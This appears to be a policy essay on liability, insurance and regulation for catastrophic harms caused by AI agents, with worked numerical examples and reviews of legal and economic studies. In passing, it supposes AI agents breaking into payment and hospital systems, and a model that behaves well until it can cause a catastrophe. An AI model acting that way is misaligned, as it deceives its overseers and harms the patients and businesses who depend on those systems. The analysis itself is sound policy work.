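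In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury. The third applies to claims over a company's products or completed work and excludes bodily injury and property damage.

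If the hospital contractor's policy contained the broadest exclusion, its insurer could refuse to pay the 60 families, who might then have to collect from the contractor's own funds. If those funds were too small, a dead patient's family could win a judgment it could not collect. The clinics could do better. Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises policyholders, notes that cyber or property insurance may still cover a business's lost income from an AI failure, so a clinic with the right policy could be paid for losses it could not recover under tort law.

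State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies, according to *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026). Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers are among the companies with approval, though they may not have added the exclusions to every policy. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Insurance Journal that broad exclusions might drive customers away, and that some insurers may instead cover AI for a higher price.

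A small market for dedicated AI insurance already exists. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Cristian Trout works, has offered up to $50 million of cover for losses caused by AI agents. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though another of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover less than 1% of a $40 billion loss.

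Sellers reports that insurance did not fully cover even a more ordinary claim, Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. According to Nolan, Anthropic has warned investors that the entire insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### One disaster under four rules

Suppose an AI agent disables payment systems and hospitals across the country, causing $40 billion in losses. The agent's developer can pay $12 billion, and everyone accepts that its model caused the harm. The victims have an even chance of proving negligence.

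Under negligence law, the victims have a 50% chance of receiving $12 billion and a 50% chance of receiving nothing, for an expected payment of $6 billion. Strict liability removes the dispute over carelessness, so they receive $12 billion. Under a shield like the one in Illinois's SB 3444, they receive nothing from the developer if it has met the shield's conditions.

The fourth rule caps liability and creates a pool like the one for nuclear accidents. The developer must carry $1 billion of insurance, and eight developers, including the responsible one, must contribute up to $2 billion each, so victims can collect up to $17 billion. If the responsible developer is bankrupt and can't pay its share, the maximum falls to $15 billion.

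The ranking changes if the responsible developer is rich. The table adds one that can pay $50 billion, more than the entire loss.

| Rule | Expected payment from a developer with $12 billion | Expected payment from a developer with $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with an even chance of proof | $6 billion | $20 billion |
| Strict liability | $12 billion | $40 billion |
| SB 3444-style shield, conditions met | Nothing | Nothing |
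| Insurance and industry pool | Up to $17 billion | Up to $17 billion |

Victims receive more under strict liability than from this pool once the developer can pay more than $17 billion. Under negligence, the threshold is $34 billion. Congress could protect victims of a rich developer by letting them collect from the pool first and then sue the developer for the rest, but developers would lose much of the protection they wanted in exchange for joining.

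The example leaves out the dispute over causation. If victims have only a 70% chance of proving that the model caused the harm, their expected payment falls from $12 billion to $8.4 billion under strict liability, and from $6 billion to $4.2 billion under negligence. Expected payments from the pool would also fall unless it paid without requiring that proof. The example also leaves out other creditors, payments from the contractor, and losses that tort law does not recognize. If lawyers took a third of a $6 billion payment, victims would receive $4 billion, and a delay of several years could force some to accept less. The example also treats the disaster as equally likely under every rule, although the rules may affect how carefully developers work.

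Better evidence could replace some of these assumed numbers. Trials over AI agents would show how often victims can get the records they need and prove causation, though settlements may keep much of that evidence private. Before such trials, researchers could give independent experts the full records of a real break-in and check whether they agree on what caused it and what would have prevented it. To estimate how much victims could be paid, lawmakers would need to know each developer's assets after secured debts, which companies in its corporate group own those assets, and the exact limits and exclusions of its insurance.

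## Whether the threat of lawsuits would prevent disasters

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. Economists call this deterrence. It works best when accidents are common and the company can afford to pay for them. AI disasters would be rare, and the worst could cost more than any developer has.

### Which precautions a developer would pay for

Suppose a developer runs a 1% risk each year of causing a $40 billion disaster, and could halve that risk by spending $150 million a year on testing and security. This precaution would prevent an average of $200 million in harm a year, so it is worth its cost. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would buy it. If the precaution cost $250 million a year, the developer would not buy it, which would also be the right decision for society.

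Now suppose the developer can pay only $12 billion before it goes bankrupt. Halving the risk saves it just $60 million a year, so it has no financial reason to spend $150 million. Under strict liability, a developer that cares only about money will buy a precaution only if

B < (a − b) × min(L, A),

where B is the yearly cost of the precaution, a and b are the yearly chances of the disaster without and with it, L is the loss, A is the most the developer can pay, and "min" means the smaller of the two. Weil's plan for punitive damages after near misses is an attempt to make up the difference.

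Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale and wrote the 2024 paper on tort law with van der Merwe. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that when a disaster would bankrupt a company, negligence law often gives it better incentives than strict liability does. Under negligence, taking a precaution can free the developer from liability altogether. In the example, a careless developer would pay an average of $120 million a year (1% of $12 billion) and a careful one would pay nothing, so the developer would spend up to $120 million a year on precautions, twice as much as under strict liability.

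That is still less than the $150 million the precaution costs, and the developer saves that much only if courts always recognize carelessness. If victims have only an even chance of proving it, taking the precaution saves the developer $60 million, the same as under strict liability. Victims could also have trouble proving causation. Because the precaution halves the risk, there is exactly a 50% probability that it would have prevented the disaster, and plaintiffs normally have to show a probability above 50%.

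Ramakrishnan expects courts to be flexible about causation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a lung disease after a Navy hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. A federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a court may find that the carelessness caused it. Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's view that courts cannot question a decision to release a model under negligence law. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to take.

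The richest developers could pay for a $40 billion disaster, so liability might persuade them to pay for precautions against one. But no developer could pay for the worst cases. Ramakrishnan imagines a company with less than $1 trillion in assets choosing between two ways to release a model. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the company has no financial reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

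Liability may even encourage risk-taking after a first disaster. A developer that expects a verdict to bankrupt it in two years could quickly release a more powerful model to try to earn enough to pay the damages. If that failed, the company would go bankrupt, as it would have anyway.

### Would developers stop looking for danger?

Liability may also discourage a developer from finding out how dangerous its model is. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help an amateur make a pathogen, and finds that it can. If an attack follows, the victims can use the result as evidence that the model contributed and that the managers knew of the danger. They would have less evidence if the company had never run the test. Ramakrishnan acknowledges, though, that a record of careful testing can also help the company's defense.

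Drug and chemical companies have the same incentive, but regulators can make them test their products. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI because no comparable regulator exists and because most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. The new state disclosure laws help somewhat, but they largely let each developer choose its own tests.

Strict liability would be at best a partial solution. Victims would no longer need evidence of carelessness, so a company would have more to lose from evidence that its model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Publishing them is riskier than keeping them private, but it leaves the developer without logs that might show an attacker used the model, so a strictly liable developer could benefit from publishing. Under negligence law,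 a jury might consider that decision careless.

Steven Shavell's theoretical work showed that strict liability can motivate a company to investigate risks, because a company that will pay for the harm anyway benefits from learning how to avoid it. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) reviews this work. Shavell's result depends on the company getting a conclusive answer at a fixed cost. A test for a poorly understood danger may produce an ambiguous result, which plaintiffs could still use even though it would help engineers less.

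Competition can discourage investigation even without lawsuits. Figueroa and colleagues write that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, but did not provide them and later disbanded the team. Fear of liability doesn't stop all disclosure. In 2026, several developers disclosed break-ins by their agents, although victims could cite those disclosures in court. The developers may have expected the victims to discover the break-ins anyway.

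One hospital system's experience gives some reason to think that being honest about mistakes need not lead to more lawsuits. From 2001, the University of Michigan's health system told patients about its mistakes and offered compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that new claims had fallen from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from about 2.1 to 0.8. However, the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan.

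Ramakrishnan suggests several changes that legislatures could consider:

- A developer that had to compensate a victim would pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm.
- It would also pay extra if it had not hired competent independent investigators to look for that kind of risk.
- After a catastrophe, directors and executives who had not arranged such investigations would be personally liable.
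- A developer and its executives could face similar penalties if it lacked a precaution that a comparable company used and that might have prevented the catastrophe.

Extra damages would work best for accidents the company can afford to pay for. They would add no deterrent if the accident would already bankrupt the developer, which is why personal liability matters for the largest disasters. Executives could not pay for a $40 billion loss either, but the threat of losing their own money might make them ask for an investigation. The last proposal would also encourage developers to be as careful as their most careful competitor.

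Ramakrishnan doesn't expect any of these changes to be enough. In a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, he called tort law the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now thinks they are appearing and wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks and let independent experts check the work.

### Ordinary accidents and extreme ones

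In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, the economists Chen and Hua (2024) reach a related conclusion with a mathematical model of a semi-autonomous product, such as a self-driving car. The AI or its human user can make a mistake that injures a third party. The AI also creates a small risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical. The company chooses how much autonomy to give the product and how much to spend on safety research.

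In this model, making the company pay more than an ordinary accident cost can benefit society, even if the company then spends less on research, because it discourages the company from giving the AI too much autonomy. If the research is "balanced", meaning that it reduces the AI's risks in general, a well-designed liability rule can lead the company to choose the right amount of both autonomy and research, but no liability rule can do this if the research is aimed only at the extreme risk.

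For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that a company's product causes $100 million a year in ordinary losses and an average of $50 million a year in extreme losses that the company would never pay for. A court could charge the company 150% of the ordinary losses, or $150 million. Research that halved both kinds of loss would then save the company $75 million, the same amount it saved society. But research that halved only the extreme losses would save society $25 million without reducing what the company paid.

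How much higher damages would improve the safety of frontier AI depends largely on which kind of safety work matters most. Better password controls might prevent both small break-ins and a four-state hospital shutdown, so higher damages for small break-ins would encourage that work. But they would do little to encourage research on detecting a model that behaves well until it can cause a catastrophe. In the published version of their paper, Chen and Hua find that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better than liability in such a case. Their model is a better guide to accidents involving AI products than to deliberate attacks, because the mistakes in it come from the AI or an ordinary user.

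### What happened in medicine, aviation and other fields

Researchers have tested deterrence most often in medicine, with mixed results. Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020). Of 20 studies of patient deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link between deaths and the risk of being sued, and five found limited evidence that greater liability was associated with fewer deaths.

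Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied American military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue over their treatment but family members could. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), they found that immunity from suits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Fear of lawsuits had apparently led doctors to order care that did little good. But Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022) that preventable injuries generally became more common after five states capped some malpractice damages.

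The effect may be weak partly because few injured patients sue. A study of New York hospitals in 1984 identified 280 patients injured by careless treatment, of whom only eight had filed malpractice claims. A large AI disaster would attract far more lawyers, so this weakness may not apply there. It is more relevant to the small accidents from which developers could learn to be careful.

Lawsuits seem to have helped more in anesthesia, where doctors used insurers' records of malpractice claims to learn how patients were dying. In 1986 the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted standards for monitoring patients during surgery. *To Err Is Human* (2000), a report by the Institute of Medicine, estimated that anesthesia deaths had fallen from two per 10,000 procedures in the early 1980s to about one per 200,000 to 300,000. Other researchers dispute the size of the decline, and better equipment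 was partly responsible for it.

A 1994 law that protected makers of older small aircraft from lawsuits allowed another test of whether liability prevents accidents. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that planes became less likely to crash once they were old enough for their makers to be exempt. Helland and Tabarrok attribute this to pilots and owners taking more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. Hospital patients don't have that kind of control over an AI agent, so the finding is a poor argument for protecting the agent's developer from their lawsuits.

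Liability can raise costs without quickly producing a safer product, as it did with the whooping cough vaccine. In 1986 the American manufacturer Lederle raised the vaccine's price to $11.40 a dose and set aside $8 of that for liability. Japan had used a vaccine with fewer side effects since 1981, but American regulators did not approve one for infants until 1996, a decade after Congress limited suits against vaccine makers.

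Two other studies give more support to combining liability with insurance. American employers pay for injuries at work whether or not they were careless, and many pay higher premiums if their workers get hurt more often. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that workplace deaths would be more than 20% higher without this system.

The other study directly examines companies that can escape liability through bankruptcy. In 2001 Texas began requiring nearly all oil and gas producers to post bonds to guarantee money for cleaning up their wells. Judson Boomhower found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) that about 6% of producers left the market, mostly small ones, and that those leaving were more likely to have poor environmental records. Pollution and other environmental problems declined among small producers, while the largest producers hardly changed their output. Compulsory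 insurance could have a similar effect on AI developers with few assets. But Texas had long experience with abandoned wells and could estimate the cost of cleaning one up.

Ramakrishnan cites a survey of research which concludes that the threat to a company's reputation often deters it more than the damages it might have to pay. Plaintiffs' lawyers also find information that regulators lack, and their investigations have helped to start car recalls. In the *Raine* case, the family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to release a model a day before Google's. Under strict liability, plaintiffs would have less need to look for such evidence, though the chance of punitive damages would still give them a reason to look.

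The suicide cases may already have changed AI products. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT about a week after the Raine family sued in August 2025, and Character.AI stopped letting minors hold open-ended chats with its characters that November. Both companies were also under pressure from regulators and the press. These changes came after people had died and their families had sued. To prevent a first catastrophe, the threat of lawsuits would have to make companies act on a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

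### What 24 experts thought would work

The research institute RAND asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy which measures would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports the results. The study used the Delphi method, in which a panel considers the same questions over several rounds. Participants normally see a summary of the group's answers between rounds and can change their own. The experts evaluated 11 categories of legal and policy measures in three online rounds in January and February 2025.

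The experts were not very optimistic about any of the categories. They were unsure whether most were desirable or feasible, and by the end they had become more skeptical that most were feasible. The two most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The three least promising were mandatory audits, government restrictions on particular actors, and mandatory safety standards. Romanosky and colleagues do not list liability in either group, so the study gives little support to the claim that it is the best or worst approach.

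The high ranking for finding and disclosing risks fits Ramakrishnan's concern that companies may avoid looking for them. As one improvement, Romanosky and colleagues suggest legal safe harbors for researchers, which could protect an outside expert who tests a model without the developer's permission. Illinois's SB 3444, by contrast, would have protected the developer from lawsuits by victims.

The experts considered whether each measure was desirable and feasible as well as whether it would prevent disasters, so a measure could rank low even if they thought it would work. An audit law, for example, might rank low because Congress seemed unlikely to pass it. The experts thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. Illinois has since passed an audit law, and the break-ins of 2026 have put more pressure on Congress, so the same panel might answer differently today.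 An overall verdict of "uncertain" could mean that everyone was unsure, or that half the panel strongly favored a measure and half opposed it. A panel of 24 people also can't measure how much a law would reduce a risk that has never produced a catastrophe.

### Rules that apply before anyone is hurt

A safety rule can require the $150 million precaution directly. If the regulator notices violations and the penalties are large enough, the developer has to buy the precaution whether it could pay $12 billion after a disaster or nothing. A regulator can also act when victims would struggle to prove who harmed them.

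Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares liability with regulation as ways to reduce risk. Regulation works better when companies can't pay for the harm or are likely to escape a lawsuit. Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risk and how to reduce it. Liability can also be cheaper to run, because courts act only after an accident, while regulators have to supervise careful companies as well as careless ones. All four considerations apply to AI catastrophes, so there are arguments for both approaches.

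If a regulator is wrong about a precaution, the public pays for the mistake. Suppose the $150 million precaution actually cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.9%. It then prevents an average of $40 million in harm a year, so a rule requiring it wastes $110 million a year. Developers know their models better than the regulator does and could spend the money on something more effective, but they need a reason to do so.

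The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator depends on the company it regulates. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification, and did not fully understand a flight-control system that could push the plane's nose down. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The threat of lawsuits didn't prevent the crashes either, although Boeing was a rich company that could expect to pay damages.

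Figueroa and colleagues find that regulation can also discourage companies from studying the harm their products might do. In their model, a company divides its resources between developing a product and studying its potential harm. In a simple version, spending 20% of them on studying harm gives a 20% chance of discovering it but lowers the chance of a successful product from 100% to 80%. The regulator can act only once the product is on the market, when it can investigate, fine the company or ban the product.

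If the expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows a product whose dangers are unknown, so a company that reveals them would only be fined for it. If the expected harm is large, the regulator may ban the product unless someone shows how harmful it is. The company could avoid the ban by investigating, but the fine would take all its profit. In both cases, the fines and bans that lead the regulator to make good decisions leave the company with no reason to investigate.

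The model covers products that companies can't easily change after discovering a danger, whereas a developer can often retrain an AI system or add a safeguard. In the model, the regulator also has to wait until the product is on sale. Ramakrishnan's preferred rules would apply earlier and require developers to investigate the dangers. Under those rules, a regulator wouldn't need to know in advance which safeguards a system needs, though it would need enough expertise to recognize a bad test.

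### Combining liability, insurance and regulation

Congress could combine regulation with liability. Lawfare points out that makers of drugs and medical devices already face both. For AI, regulators could require tests for the most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and courts could deal with carelessness that regulators had not anticipated. This combination would work only if following the rules didn't automatically protect a company from lawsuits.

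Insurance could make liability more effective by increasing the amount of money at stake. If the developer in the first example had to carry $32 billion of cover, and the insurer charged a premium equal to the expected payout, halving the risk would cut the premium by $160 million. The $150 million precaution would then save the developer money. But if private insurers would provide only $500 million of cover, as they do for a nuclear site, the premium would fall by $2.5 million.

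Insurance also depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) argued to the experts who advised Governor Newsom after the SB 1047 veto that insurance alone would probably not make companies pay for the harm they cause. A developer that owes victims nothing has little to insure, and its insurer has no reason to ask about safety. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) draw on experience with cybersecurity and are more doubtful about relying on liability and insurance together.

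A developer might give security teams access to an AI model a few months before its wider release, so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their software. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses an economic model to study this kind of head start for systems that can help both attackers and defenders. In Gans's model, a longer head start generally calls for the same or greater liability, because the incentives it creates can work while attackers are still shut out. But if the delay hurts everyone else, a shorter head start with only partial liability may be better.

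Neither the threat of lawsuits nor insurance will lead companies to fund all the research that would make AI safer, because a developer's rivals share the benefit. A supporter of liability, writing for LawAI, concedes that liability is not an effective tool for this problem. Public funding, or the fees that Trout proposes, would have to pay for the rest.

Counting disasters would be a slow way to find out which combination works. If five developers each had a 1% yearly risk of causing a disaster, they would cause one every 20 years on average. If a law halved that risk, the average would fall to one every 40 years, and it could take more than a century to be confident that the law had made a difference.

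Smaller incidents could provide evidence sooner, but reports of them might rise because companies had become more honest, or fall because they had stopped looking. Independent testers could avoid this problem by giving every developer's models the same tests before and after a new law took effect. Auditors could compare the dangers they found with those the developer had already recorded, which would show whether companies were avoiding bad news. Insurers could publish how much they reduced premiums for each precaution, and whether customers who took it later had fewer break-ins.
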